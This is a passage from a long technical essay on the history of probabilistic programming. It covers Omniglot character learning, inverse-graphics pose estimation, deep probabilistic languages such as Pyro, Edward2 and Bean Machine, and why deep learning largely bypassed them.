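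Blackwell and colleagues conclude that database users need inference that is guaranteed to be accurate, because these users are unlikely to know the mathematics needed to diagnose a failure. They may also not know how to turn their knowledge into a model. BayesDB, a system from the group behind Venture, therefore builds a baseline model automatically from a table of data and answers questions in a language similar to SQL, the standard database language. Inference can be exact because the system limits what the models may contain. Packages such as brms give Stan users something similar.

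A later DARPA programme, Data Driven Discovery, aimed to automate the choice of model itself. Oxford was to build a compiler that would turn a probabilistic program into a neural network able to do the inference quickly. Wood, Teng and Zinkov (2019) report in *HASTY* that they had not completed a first version when their contract ended.

### How deep learning reached the same goals

Deep learning met several of PPAML's objectives without probabilistic programming. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch soon afterwards. With either library, an engineer could define and train a network in a few dozen lines of code and combine parts that other people had written for images, text or sound.

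Pretrained models then reduced the expertise and data that users needed. An engineer could download a network already trained on a million photographs and adapt it with a few hundred of their own. DARPA had promised applications that would need less data, and pretrained models needed less from the user because whoever trained the original network had already collected most of it. Language models reduced the expertise needed further, and people who can't program can now describe a task in ordinary language or ask a model to write the software for it.

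These users can also count a model's errors on examples with known answers. The pollster can't check a posterior for the true level of support this way, because nobody observes that level directly.

Deep learning did much less to meet the objective of building domain knowledge into models. In the Figaro model of desktop tasks, a programmer can find and change the line that lets a user return to unfinished work, then rerun the analysis, but a neural network trained on the same events has no such line to edit.

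## Reading characters and 3D scenes: the contest with neural networks

In computer vision, researchers tried probabilistic programs and neural networks on the same tasks. One was to recognise an unfamiliar handwritten character from a single example, and another was to work out the positions of objects from a camera image. The probabilistic programs did better on both for a time, mainly when training data were scarce. Neural networks have since caught up on the first task and now perform best on the second.

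### A program that draws characters

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, introduced Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents each character as a small program for drawing it. In the notation of the earlier examples, the model is roughly:

```
def new_character():
    strokes = []
    for i in range(sample(StrokeCount())):
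        start = sample(Relation(strokes))   # where the pen goes down
        curves = sample(Movements())        # what it draws before lifting
        strokes.append((start, curves))
    return strokes

def write(character):
    path = sample(Wobble(character))        # no two copies are alike
    return [sample(Bernoulli(ink(path, p))) for p in pixels]
```

The first function creates a kind of character, and the second produces one person's copy of it. A stroke starts when the pen touches the page and ends when the pen lifts. It consists of shorter movements separated by brief pauses. Each movement is a variation on one of 1,250 basic curves, and the choice of curve depends on the one before. Half of all strokes begin partway along an earlier stroke, as the stem of a T does, 11 per cent at the end of one, 5 per cent at the start of one, and the rest anywhere on the page.

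The probability of a character and one image of it is therefore

P(character) × P(pen path | character) × P(image | pen path)

To learn a character from one image, the software has to find drawing programs that make this product large. Lake and colleagues found generic MCMC slow for this and prone to getting stuck on poor solutions. They wrote their own search in Matlab:

1. Thin every line in the image to a width of one pixel, and mark the points where lines end or fork.
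2. Trace the lines many times with a simulated pen that moves at random but prefers small turns. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line as 90. In a T, a pen that is moving along the bar will usually carry straight on past the stem, then lift and draw the stem separately.
3. Divide each stroke into basic movements, and keep the few tracings with the highest prior probability.
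4. Adjust the curves until the drawing fits the original pixels, and try other orders and directions for the strokes.
5. Run a short Markov chain from each result to estimate how much the character's shape might vary.

To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL adjusts the best five programs to fit it and calculates how probable the second image is, given the first. Like NET-VISA, BPL uses the data to propose a few candidates and the model to score them, but neither search would work on a different model.

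### Learning from one example

The team tested BPL on Omniglot, its own dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Paid online workers had drawn each character 20 times in all, with a mouse or trackpad. The researchers trained BPL on 964 characters from 30 of the alphabets. In the test, BPL saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet that someone else had drawn. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

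| | Errors |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one continuous stroke | 14.0% |

A convolutional network is the standard kind of neural network for images. The Siamese version learned to predict whether two images show the same character. Its designers enlarged the training set with distorted copies of its images.

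The test had 400 trials, so BPL made about 13 mistakes and people about 18, which is too close to rank them. The people also answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. BPL's lead over the standard convolutional network is much larger and seems to have come from modeling characters as separate strokes. The one-stroke version in the last row still used Bayesian inference but did no better than that network.

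BPL also needed less training data. When Lake and colleagues retrained the models on two different sets of only five alphabets, BPL's error rates were 4.3 and 4.0 per cent, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

Recognition was one of five tasks. For the other four, the researchers ran "visual Turing tests", in which judges saw sets of drawings by people next to sets by BPL and had to pick out the machine's. A score of 50 per cent means the judges could not tell them apart.

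| Task | Judges' score |
|---|---|
| Draw a new example of a character | 52% |
| The same, shown as a film of the pen moving | 59% |
| Invent a character to fit a given alphabet | 49% |
| Invent any character | 51% |

On the first of these tasks, only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. The researchers redrew people's strokes with the same simulated ink, so judges could rely only on the shapes. Judges could still detect a weaker version of BPL. Their score rose to 80 per cent when the researchers removed what BPL had learned about how much copies of a character vary.

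BPL had help that the neural networks lacked. It learned its 1,250 curves and their usual order from Omniglot's recordings of pen movements, whereas the networks trained on images alone. The designers also supplied the basic structure: a pen that goes down and up, strokes made of smaller movements, four ways for a stroke to begin, and a model of ink. During the test, BPL received only images, as the networks did. The researchers noted that BPL did not represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts, such as the bar that some people put through a 7.

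### How neural networks caught up on Omniglot

Omniglot became a popular benchmark, but many researchers used an easier version of the test. From 2016, they often took the 20 characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. They also trained on more alphabets and rotated every training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, counting each rotation as a new character. This gave them 4,800 characters to train on.

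The new methods mostly relied on meta-learning. Instead of training a network once to tell hundreds of characters apart, researchers trained it on tens of thousands of small problems that each had the same form as the test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the results and retrained one of the best methods, the prototypical network, on the original test:

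| Method | Original test, 30 alphabets | Original test, 5 alphabets | Original test, extra training characters | Easier test, extra training characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | | | |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The prototypical network made 4.0 per cent errors on the easier test but 13.7 per cent on the original one, no better than the convolutional network of 2015. The attentive recurrent comparator, which switches back and forth between two images, made fewer errors than BPL or people. Its training data included rotated characters, and the images were also stretched and shifted at random.

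Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a system that trains on thousands of characters doesn't learn as people do. The objection matters for a theory of human learning, but much less to an engineer who wants software that reads characters, because rotating the training images takes almost no effort.

*The Omniglot challenge* found less progress on the other tasks. Some networks could draw new examples of a character, but their drawings often varied too much or too little, and nobody had given them a visual Turing test. No new system had attempted all five tasks. The original challenge was to build one model that could do them all, since a person who learns a letter can recognise it, write it and break it into parts without separate training for each.

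Neural networks have since closed the classification gap even without extra training characters. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), they had previously needed heavy augmentation of the training data to reach human-level accuracy on the original test. The paper's network, which compares parts of one image with parts of another, exceeded human accuracy without augmentation.

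A hybrid model made progress on the other tasks. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) describes a program that draws characters stroke by stroke, as BPL does, but uses neural networks for the probabilities of the strokes. Given one image of a character, the model handled four kinds of task.

### Vision as inverse graphics

Video games and films use graphics software to turn a description of a scene into an image. Inverse graphics starts with an image and infers the scene. A probabilistic program can state this problem neatly by drawing a random scene from the prior, rendering it, and conditioning on the result looking like the original image.

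Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, in *Picture* (2015), presented a PPL for such programs. The main computer vision conference of that year gave the paper an honourable mention for best paper. Inference in Picture is a loop:

1. Propose a scene, including the shapes and positions of objects, the lighting and the camera.
2. Render it.
3. Compare the rendering with the photograph.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, change something in the current scene, and return to step 2.

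Comparing pixels works poorly unless the rendering is very realistic, so Picture can instead compare outlines, or features that a deep neural network extracts from both images.

The Picture program for faces has about 20 lines. It divides a face into nose, eyes, lips and outline, and describes each part with 99 numbers for shape and 99 for colouring. Camera and lighting add two numbers each, so the sampler has to find nearly 800 values that all affect the same image. Changing one at a time took too long, so Kulkarni and colleagues had the sampler change many at once and also gave it good starting points. They rendered about 100,000 random faces in advance and stored each with its features. For a new photograph, Picture looks up similar stored faces and proposes variations on them. Like inference compilation in Etalumis, this does much of the computation before the data arrive.

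A second program estimated the posture of people in about 50 photographs. Many of the people were sitting, with parts of their bodies hidden. On average, the program located heads, arms and feet more accurately than a trained detector of the time. It lets knees bend only in natural ways, which helps when a leg is out of sight. Most of its failures involved arms, which are small and hard to outline. The researchers did not report the time per image, but acknowledged that the detector was much faster. Using the detector to suggest postures to their program made it faster and more accurate.

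### Finding objects on a table

To pick up a mug, a robot needs the mug's pose, the six numbers that describe its position and orientation. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) estimates pose with a program written in Gen, the MIT language that lets users design their own inference. The program uses images from a camera that records the distance to each point as well as its colour. It learns each object's shape from five images and represents that shape as a grid of small cubes.

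Under its prior, objects often lie flat on other objects. If only a corner of a box is visible but the box is probably lying on the table, few orientations remain plausible. The program has to infer which object rests on which, so one of its moves changes these relationships while leaving every object in place.

3DP3 renders each proposed scene as a cloud of points and scores it against the measured points. The probability density of one measured point is

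C / B + (1 − C) × s / v

where C is the probability that the measurement is stray, B is the volume of the whole scene, s is the share of rendered points within a small distance of the measured one, and v is the volume of a ball with that distance as its radius. The first term is never zero, so a few bad measurements can't rule out the right scene.

The team compared 3DP3 with DenseFusion, a neural pose estimator, on 2,949 real images of 21 kinds of household object. An estimate counted as correct if the object's surface was, on average, within half a centimetre of where it should be. 3DP3 was more accurate for 17 of the 21 objects, equal for one and less accurate for three. Some examples:

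| Object | 3DP3 | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 93% | 50% |
| Scissors | 75% | 20% |
| Large clamp | 68% | 25% |
| Mug | 89% | 92% |
| Coffee can | 74% | 84% |

3DP3 and DenseFusion had nearly equal accuracy on most objects with a tolerance of two centimetres. In this test 3DP3 started from DenseFusion's estimates, so the results show that a program can correct a neural network's mistakes, but they don't show that it can replace the network.

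A second test, without this help, used 2,000 synthetic images showing unfamiliar viewpoints, stacked objects and objects partly out of view. 3DP3 usually did much better than DenseFusion. For a cracker box standing alone, it scored 55 per cent to DenseFusion's 16. When another object partly hid the box, DenseFusion did better, scoring 59 per cent to 3DP3's 37. Overall, 3DP3 took about 20 times as long as DenseFusion, which is a serious drawback for a robot.

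### Faster search on a GPU

*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) addressed the speed problem with a GPU version of Gen. GPUs can render thousands of small scenes at once, so Bayes3D replaces most of the random walk with a systematic coarse-to-fine search.

Suppose an object stands on a table, and the unknowns are two coordinates and an angle. Checking every combination of 64 values for each would take 64³, or about 262,000, renderings. A coarse-to-fine search might first divide each range into four, which gives 64 combinations. It scores them, picks a promising one, and divides that region the same way. After three rounds, it reaches the same precision with only 192 renderings. But it can miss the right answer if that answer lies in a region that scores poorly at low resolution. Bayes3D therefore chooses regions at random in proportion to their scores and runs several searches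 in parallel, so that some can still find it.

When a scene has several objects, Bayes3D uses sequential Monte Carlo to add them to its model one at a time. With only one object in the model, most of the image is unexplained, and the program treats the unexplained points as stray measurements. Each added object accounts for more of these points.

In one test, Bayes3D followed a camera moving around a single object in synthetic video, with the starting position given:

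| Image size | Time per frame | Typical error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | about 10 ms | 1.5 to 3.7 degrees |
| 200 × 200 | about 70 ms | 0.7 to 1.3 degrees |

This is fast enough for a robot, but tracking one known object is much easier than interpreting a cluttered scene from scratch. The model also assumes that objects stand on the table and never on each other.

Bayes3D also reports its uncertainty. If a mug's handle is hidden behind the mug, many orientations fit the image equally well, and the posterior covers all of them. The convolutional networks that the team trained to estimate the same distribution needed orders of magnitude more training data and did worse on images unlike those they had trained on. But these networks were small and trained from scratch, and they were not the best pose estimators available.

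Neural pose estimators have improved a great deal. MegaPose (2022) and Nvidia's FoundationPose (2024) can estimate the pose of an object that wasn't in their training data, given a 3D model of it. FoundationPose can also work from a few reference images instead. Both were trained on large numbers of synthetic images. *Bayes3D* cites MegaPose but doesn't compare its own method with it, so its results don't show that probabilistic programs are competitive with current neural methods on accuracy.

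MegaPose and FoundationPose also propose a pose, render the object and compare the rendering with the photograph. But they use trained networks to correct the pose and pick the best candidate, whereas 3DP3 uses an explicit likelihood and Metropolis–Hastings. Inverse graphics has therefore survived in neural pose estimation, but without the explicit probability model that a robot could use to judge how uncertain a pose is.

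### Do machines need causal models to learn like people?

The results on characters led to a broader argument about AI. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguished two views of learning. In one, a system finds patterns in data that let it predict a label or a reward. In the other, it builds a model of what causes the data, and can use the model to explain, imagine and plan. The paper argued that human learning is mainly of the second kind, and that machines would need three things to match it:

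- causal models of how the world produces what they observe
- some early grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, as infants have
- the ability to build new concepts from familiar parts, and to learn new tasks faster because of earlier ones

BPL was the main example of the first and third. Another example came from Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network DQN trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent of the professional's score, but one of these still played almost randomly after two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

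A person who understands Frostbite can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every floe exactly once. DQN had learned which moves raise the score, so it would need substantial retraining for either goal.

Lake and colleagues anticipated the objection that comparing people with DQN is unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game and DQN brings none. They agreed that people have this advantage and said it supported their point, since a machine that learns like a person must also start with rich knowledge. They left open whether that knowledge should be built in or learned.

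DeepMind researchers took up that question in a published reply, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that intelligence needs internal models but wanted machines to learn them with as little hand-engineering as possible. They pointed out that a designer can write down a model of falling objects or of people's goals because physics and psychology are mature sciences. They doubted that anyone could do the same for human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

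Botvinick and colleagues also questioned the claim that BPL learns from little data, because its designers had built their extensive knowledge of writing into it. They called this knowledge the designers' own "pretraining" and saw no reason to prefer it to knowledge that a network acquires from examples. They cited a network that could draw new versions of a character after seeing one example. The same design also worked on faces, which BPL could not handle because faces have no pen strokes.

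In their reply, the neural network researchers accepted built-in structure but wanted the assumptions to be general enough to apply to many subjects. Convolutional networks, for example, assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, and this assumption had helped start the revival of neural networks.

Later evidence supports much of the reply. Language models now discuss cooking and skating, though nobody wrote a model of either for them. They also accept new goals in plain words. EfficientZero (2021), a game-playing system that learns a model of each game inside a neural network, exceeded the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Frostbite, however, was among its weakest games. Training can even produce composition. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a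 standard network on a long series of small made-up languages. The network then combined new words according to new rules about as well as people did.

The evidence against neural networks mostly concerns how much training they need and how far their results extend. Language models are trained on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. When trained on five alphabets, BPL made about a seventh as many errors as the prototypical network. Lake and Baroni's network still failed when it had to produce longer outputs than those it was trained on.

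How much this matters depends on the purpose. Psychologists want to explain how children learn from the experience they have, so a network that needs thousands of times as much is a poor explanation. Engineers can train a network once and use it for many tasks, whereas a model like BPL takes expert work for every new subject.

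## Edward, Pyro and the attempt to join deep learning

From 2016 several groups built PPLs on deep learning libraries, so that a probabilistic program could contain neural networks, run on GPUs and compute its gradients automatically. Dustin Tran and colleagues at Columbia University released Edward, which uses TensorFlow, in 2016. Tran then moved to Google and rewrote it as Edward2, which became part of Google's TensorFlow Probability library. Uber's AI laboratory released Pyro, which uses PyTorch, in late 2017, and Facebook later released Bean Machine. *Probabilistic Programming for Deep Learning* (Tran, 2020) describes the aim as developing new models and algorithms at scales of up to billions of parameters.

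### Variational inference step by step

No sampler of the time could handle models of that size on large datasets, so Edward and Pyro relied mainly on variational inference. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, which Pyro calls the guide, and adjusts q until the two are close. If x is the data and z stands for all the hidden variables, then for any guide

log p(x) = average over q of log [ p(x, z) / q(z) ] + KL(q ‖ posterior)

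The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the guide from the posterior, which is never negative. The first term, usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, therefore can't exceed the log marginal likelihood, log p(x). Since log p(x) doesn't depend on the guide, any change to the guide that raises the bound shrinks the divergence by the same amount. The bound contains only the guide and p(x, z), the prior times the likelihood, so an optimiser can raise it without computing the posterior.

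To do so, the optimiser needs the slope of the bound with respect to the guide's settings, and the bound is an average over random draws. If the guide is a bell curve with mean m and spread s, the software can write each draw as

z = m + s × ε

where ε comes from a standard bell curve. The randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the settings, and automatic differentiation can trace how a small change in m or s affects the result. The software can also estimate the slope from a small batch of data, which works badly in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

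This method fails for yes-or-no choices, such as whether the sack contains another parcel, because a small change in the settings usually doesn't change the outcome. A more general method, which multiplies each result by the slope of log q at the draw, works for any random choice but is noisier. Suppose z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the average of z² with respect to the mean is then 4. Both methods give 4 on average, but the general one needs about 22 times as many draws for the same precision. Variational inference is therefore least efficient for the feature that distinguishes universal languages, random choices that decide which other choices exist.

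### The variational autoencoder

The standard example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. It assumes that a short list of hidden numbers lies behind each image, and it learns to turn those numbers into pixels. In the notation of the earlier examples:

```
def model(image):
    z = sample(Normal(zeros(20), ones(20)))
    observe(Bernoulli(decoder(z)), image)

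def guide(image):
    mean, spread = encoder(image)
    return sample(Normal(mean, spread))
```

The decoder is a neural network that gives each pixel a probability of being on. The encoder is a second network that looks at an image and proposes values for the 20 numbers. For one image the bound is

average over the guide of log p(image | z) − KL(guide ‖ prior)

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from z, and the second penalises guides that are far from the prior. Each training step takes a batch of images, draws a z for each and adjusts both networks to raise the bound. Inference on a new image then takes one pass through the encoder, so this is a form of amortised inference. *Pyro* (Bingham, Chen and colleagues, 2018) fits the whole program, including the training loop, into about 20 lines.

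### What the approximation loses

Suppose an analyst knows that the 12 kg sack holds exactly two parcels. The first could weigh anything from 2 to 10 kg, and the second makes up the rest. The posterior standard deviation of each weight is therefore 2.3 kg. The most common kind of guide, called mean-field, gives every unknown its own independent bell curve. The best such guide for the sack has a standard deviation of only 0.1 kg for each weight. It can't represent the second weight falling as the first rises, so it can keep the total near 12 kg only by keeping both weights almost fixed.

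The program might then report 7.3 and 4.7 kg, each plus or minus 0.1 kg. From another starting point, it might report 5 and 7 kg with the same margin of error. The bound also underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 30, which could mislead someone comparing this model with another.

A guide that allows for correlations would do much better here, but the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of unknowns. A network with a million weights would have about 500 billion. In a VAE, a poor approximation affects the model too, because training fits the decoder to the bound rather than to the marginal likelihood.

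The loss may not show up in predictions. For Facebook's PPL Bench, Kulkarni and colleagues fitted a model that infers the true labels of 10,000 items from the answers of 100 fallible people. Stan's NUTS sampler took 485 seconds and its mean-field variational method took 15, and the two predicted held-out data equally well. A guide with correlations took 36 seconds and reached a slightly different score, although it could have represented everything the mean-field guide could. This test compares only predictions, though, and in the sack example the mean-field guide would predict the reading on the scale quite well while being far too confident about each parcel.

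### Edward2's speed and what produced it

In 2018 Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, in *Simple, Distributed, and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming*, timed one step of NUTS on a logistic regression with 581,012 observations:

| System | Hardware | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | One processor thread | 201 ms |
| PyMC3 | Six-core processor | 74.8 ms |
| Edward2 | Six-core processor | 68.4 ms |
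| Edward2 | 1 GPU | 9.7 ms |
| Edward2 | 8 GPUs | 2.3 ms |

The paper reports that Edward2 was 100 times faster than Stan and 37 times faster than PyMC3, though its own timings imply about 87 and 33. Nearly all of this speedup came from the hardware, since Edward2 was only 9 per cent faster than PyMC3 on the same processor. Edward2 added almost nothing to the running time of hand-written TensorFlow code, which took 9.5 milliseconds on one GPU.

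The team also trained two image generators on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and speed rose in proportion to the number of chips from 1 to 256. This was an advance for PPLs, which had struggled with models of more than 50 million parameters. But one generator, the Image Transformer, has no hidden variables. It predicts each pixel value from the previous ones, and only one line of the model in the published program uses Edward2, to turn the network's outputs into probabilities. The other generator, a relative of the VAE, has hidden variables. Neither test involved a posterior over the network's weights.

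To reach this scale, the team also gave up automatic inference. Edward2 provides random variables and a way to intercept them as a program runs, but users write the training procedure themselves. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this removes conveniences many practitioners want. They argue that the usual separation of model from inference makes very large models hard to build, because someone has to decide which chip does each part of the calculation.

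Pyro kept more of the automation and was slower than plain PyTorch. In Bingham and colleagues' test, one training update of a small VAE took 6.8 milliseconds in Pyro and 3.8 in PyTorch. With larger networks the times were 10.1 and 7.7, so the relative overhead shrank as the networks grew. Pyro also made the guide easy to change. The team reproduced a published model of Bach chorales and improved its score with a few extra lines of code.

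### Bean Machine returns to a restricted language

Tehrani, Arora and colleagues at Facebook had a different complaint about languages like Pyro. They argued in *Bean Machine* (2020) that writing a program as a sequence of steps makes it very hard to work out which hidden variables depend on which. In their language, each random variable is a separate Python function, so the software can find the dependencies by following the calls between functions.

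The first version, written in Python, was general but slow. Nimar Arora then built a second engine in C++, which gained its speed from a fixed graph, as BUGS had three decades earlier. It accepts mostly single numbers and a limited set of distributions and operations. Lippert explains in *Bean Machine Retrospective, part 6* that these restrictions could make inference orders of magnitude faster, but users had to spell out every node of the graph. He spent three years on a compiler to produce these graphs from ordinary Bean Machine programs. The compiler "barely" worked, was quite slow, and mainly suited the models the team had needed to compile.

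In PPL Bench, the best system depended on the model. On a logistic regression with 200,000 data points, Bean Machine finished in 19 minutes and Stan in 2.8 hours, but Stan produced about 15 times as many effective draws per second. JAGS, the oldest system in the comparison, was the fastest on a topic model with yes-or-no unknowns, taking 0.7 seconds with 3,000 words and 100 topics, compared with 299 seconds for PyMC3 and 439 for Stan. Stan can't sample yes-or-no variables directly, so the researchers had to replace each with continuous numbers.

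### Bugs and leaky abstractions

Dutta and colleagues tested Edward, Pyro and Stan with ProbFuzz, a tool that generates small probabilistic programs by filling in templates with random distributions, parameters and data. It runs each program on several systems and flags crashes, impossible values and disagreements. The researchers found 67 new bugs: 45 in Pyro, 16 in Edward and 6 in Stan. These counts include faults in the underlying deep learning libraries.

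Most of the bugs were less alarming than the total suggests. Fifty-four concerned array sizes or values outside the permitted range, and 30 of the 51 fixes that developers accepted were in a single contribution to PyTorch. Only five were accuracy bugs, but these are the hardest for a user to notice. In one example, every y was exactly seven times the corresponding x, and the program had to estimate that factor. Edward, Pyro and BUGS gave answers near 7, but Stan's average was close to 1. The program gave another variable a prior that covers only values between 0 and 1, but Stan requires users to declare such limits separately. Stan printed a warning, but it often prints such warnings on runs that turn out fine.

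Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel (2018), in *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages*, called Edward and Pyro "hard to use and understand". The three IBM researchers wrote the same programs in both languages and had to use features of several layers of software at once, from Edward or Pyro down to TensorFlow or PyTorch, NumPy and Python. Error messages rarely pointed to the line at fault. Variational inference also required a guide for every model and made tuning harder than in ordinary deep learning.

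Baudart and colleagues studied only a few examples, when Pyro was just months old. Some of their criticisms were about immature software, which developers can fix. A more basic criticism was that the weights of a neural network are just as opaque inside a probabilistic program as outside it. They also noted that nobody had yet shown on interesting datasets that Edward or Pyro could learn from little data, which is one of the main reasons to want a probabilistic model.

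### What happened to the teams

Uber handed Pyro to an open-source foundation in February 2019, according to The Linux Foundation's *Pyro Probabilistic Programming Language Becomes Newest LF Deep Learning Project* (2019). In May 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, Uber cut about 6,700 jobs and said it would close its AI laboratory. The chief executive cited costs and a greater focus on the core business, according to Synced's *Ex Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020). The laboratory's chief scientist had been Ghahramani, who had predicted in *Nature* that probabilistic programming could prove revolutionary.

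Pyro continued after the closure. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Pyro's maintainers as community contributors and a team at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Much of the activity has moved to NumPyro, a version built on JAX. As of May 2026, the latest NumPyro release on PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, was from March 2026, and the latest Pyro release was from June 2024.

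Bean Machine did not survive. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, including everyone in its Probability division. VentureBeat's *Meta layoffs hit entire ML research team focused on infrastructure* quotes a member of the division who counted 50 people in it, 19 of them working on Bayesian modelling. Facebook Research archived the code in December 2023.

In *A long expected update*, Lippert (2022) writes that the team's models regularly saved the company millions of dollars a year more than they cost. One model estimated which of two content reviewers was more likely to be right when they disagreed, which saved the cost of a third reviewer. Another predicted which experiments were too small to give a reliable result. But Lippert also writes that a team that cuts other teams' costs is "not on anyone's critical path". Lippert had just lost the job and gives no financial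 records to support the claimed savings, though the examples are specific and plausible.

Both closures were part of much larger cuts, so they are weak evidence that the technology failed. But they suggest that neither company thought its main products depended on it. Google's TensorFlow Probability library lasted longer than Edward and gained a JAX version.

### Why deep learning users didn't need a PPL

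The most successful neural networks avoid the calculation that PPLs exist to automate. A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

log p(text) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + …

The formula contains no hidden variables to average over, so training raises this sum directly. The model is still probabilistic, and users can sample from it, but a standard deep learning library already provides everything it needs.

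Researchers working on image generation found other ways round the problem. Generative adversarial networks train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, without computing a likelihood. Diffusion models have hidden variables, which are increasingly noisy copies of the image, but their guide is a fixed procedure for adding noise, so the model doesn't have to learn it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that training can then be as simple as having a network predict the added noise and minimising the squared error. The theory comes from variational inference, but people writing the training code can largely ignore it.

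Even for a VAE, a PPL saves little work. PyTorch's own examples include a VAE written in ordinary PyTorch, which Bingham and colleagues used for comparison. A programmer who uses one kind of model repeatedly can derive its bound once and copy the code.

### Bayesian neural networks

PPLs also offered deep learning a way to build Bayesian neural networks, which have a posterior over their weights instead of a single setting. Such a network averages its predictions over many plausible settings, which should make it less confident on inputs unlike its training data.

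*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) measured what this could achieve by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modest networks with 512 TPU devices. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, whereas ordinary training takes perhaps a few hundred in total. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the Bayesian network classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly, compared with about 83 per cent for one conventionally trained network.

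Methods that needed far less computation gave most of the same gain. In a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their predictions. An ensemble scored between 88 and 89 per cent in the same comparison, which used no altered copies of the training images. In the 2015 ResNet paper, shifting and flipping the training images took a single network of similar design past 91 per cent. The two networks differ in some details, but their scores show how little an engineer would gain from the exact posterior.

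The Bayesian networks also did worse than conventional ones on corrupted images, where their uncertainty should have helped most. A follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explains why. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the data contain no information about their weights, which stay as random under the posterior as they were under the prior. When noise lights up the corners, these random weights disturb the prediction. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes them towards zero, so they do no harm.

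The deeper mismatch between probabilistic programming and deep learning is in the priors. A seismologist can state a sensible prior for the depth of an earthquake, but nobody knows anything in advance about one weight among millions in a neural network. Researchers therefore choose priors for weights mostly for convenience, and lose the main advantage of writing a model down.

Later work has greatly reduced the computation needed for approximate posteriors. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) trained GPT-2 and large image classifiers with a mean-field guide. Its optimiser, IVON, matched or beat the standard optimiser, Adam, with nearly the same amount of computation and gave better estimates of uncertainty. Engineers can use IVON in place of Adam without writing a probabilistic program.

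### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Two well-known essays offer more general explanations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The Omniglot results fit this account, since networks trained on more characters overtook a program with a carefully designed model of handwriting.

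Sutton's lesson fits probabilistic programming as a whole less well. He counts hidden Markov models, which are probabilistic models with hidden variables, among the winners in speech recognition. General-purpose inference is also the kind of general method that the essay favours, but it gained little from extra computation. In the example of the fifty districts, each new district multiplies the number of importance-sampling runs by about five, so doubling the computer's speed adds less than half a district. Stan's sampler scales far better, but it still has to go through all the data for every step. A neural network trained with twice the computation usually improves by a small but predictable amount. The lesson also assumes that data can grow along with computing power, which isn't true of nuclear tests.

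Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Neural networks themselves lost out for decades, until researchers began training them on GPUs, chips developed for video games. Chip makers then designed new hardware around large matrix products, the main operation in neural networks, which increased neural networks' advantage.

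Probabilistic programs that branch run inefficiently on this hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If each thread runs the sack program once, it draws two parcels on average, but the longest of the 32 runs draws more than six on average. The other threads have to wait for it, which wastes about two thirds of the group's capacity. Edward2 had a similar problem with TensorFlow, because Tran and colleagues found recursion hard to express in TensorFlow's own operations. Their NUTS sampler therefore needed a slower mode that had only preliminary support for TPUs.

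These losses are large enough to influence what researchers build. But a factor of three, or even the factor of 87 between Stan and Edward2 on eight GPUs, is small compared with the 10³⁴ runs that importance sampling needs for fifty districts. The hardware lottery explains some of the gap in speed, but better chips would not have made inference reliable on arbitrary programs.

### TabPFN and the programmed prior

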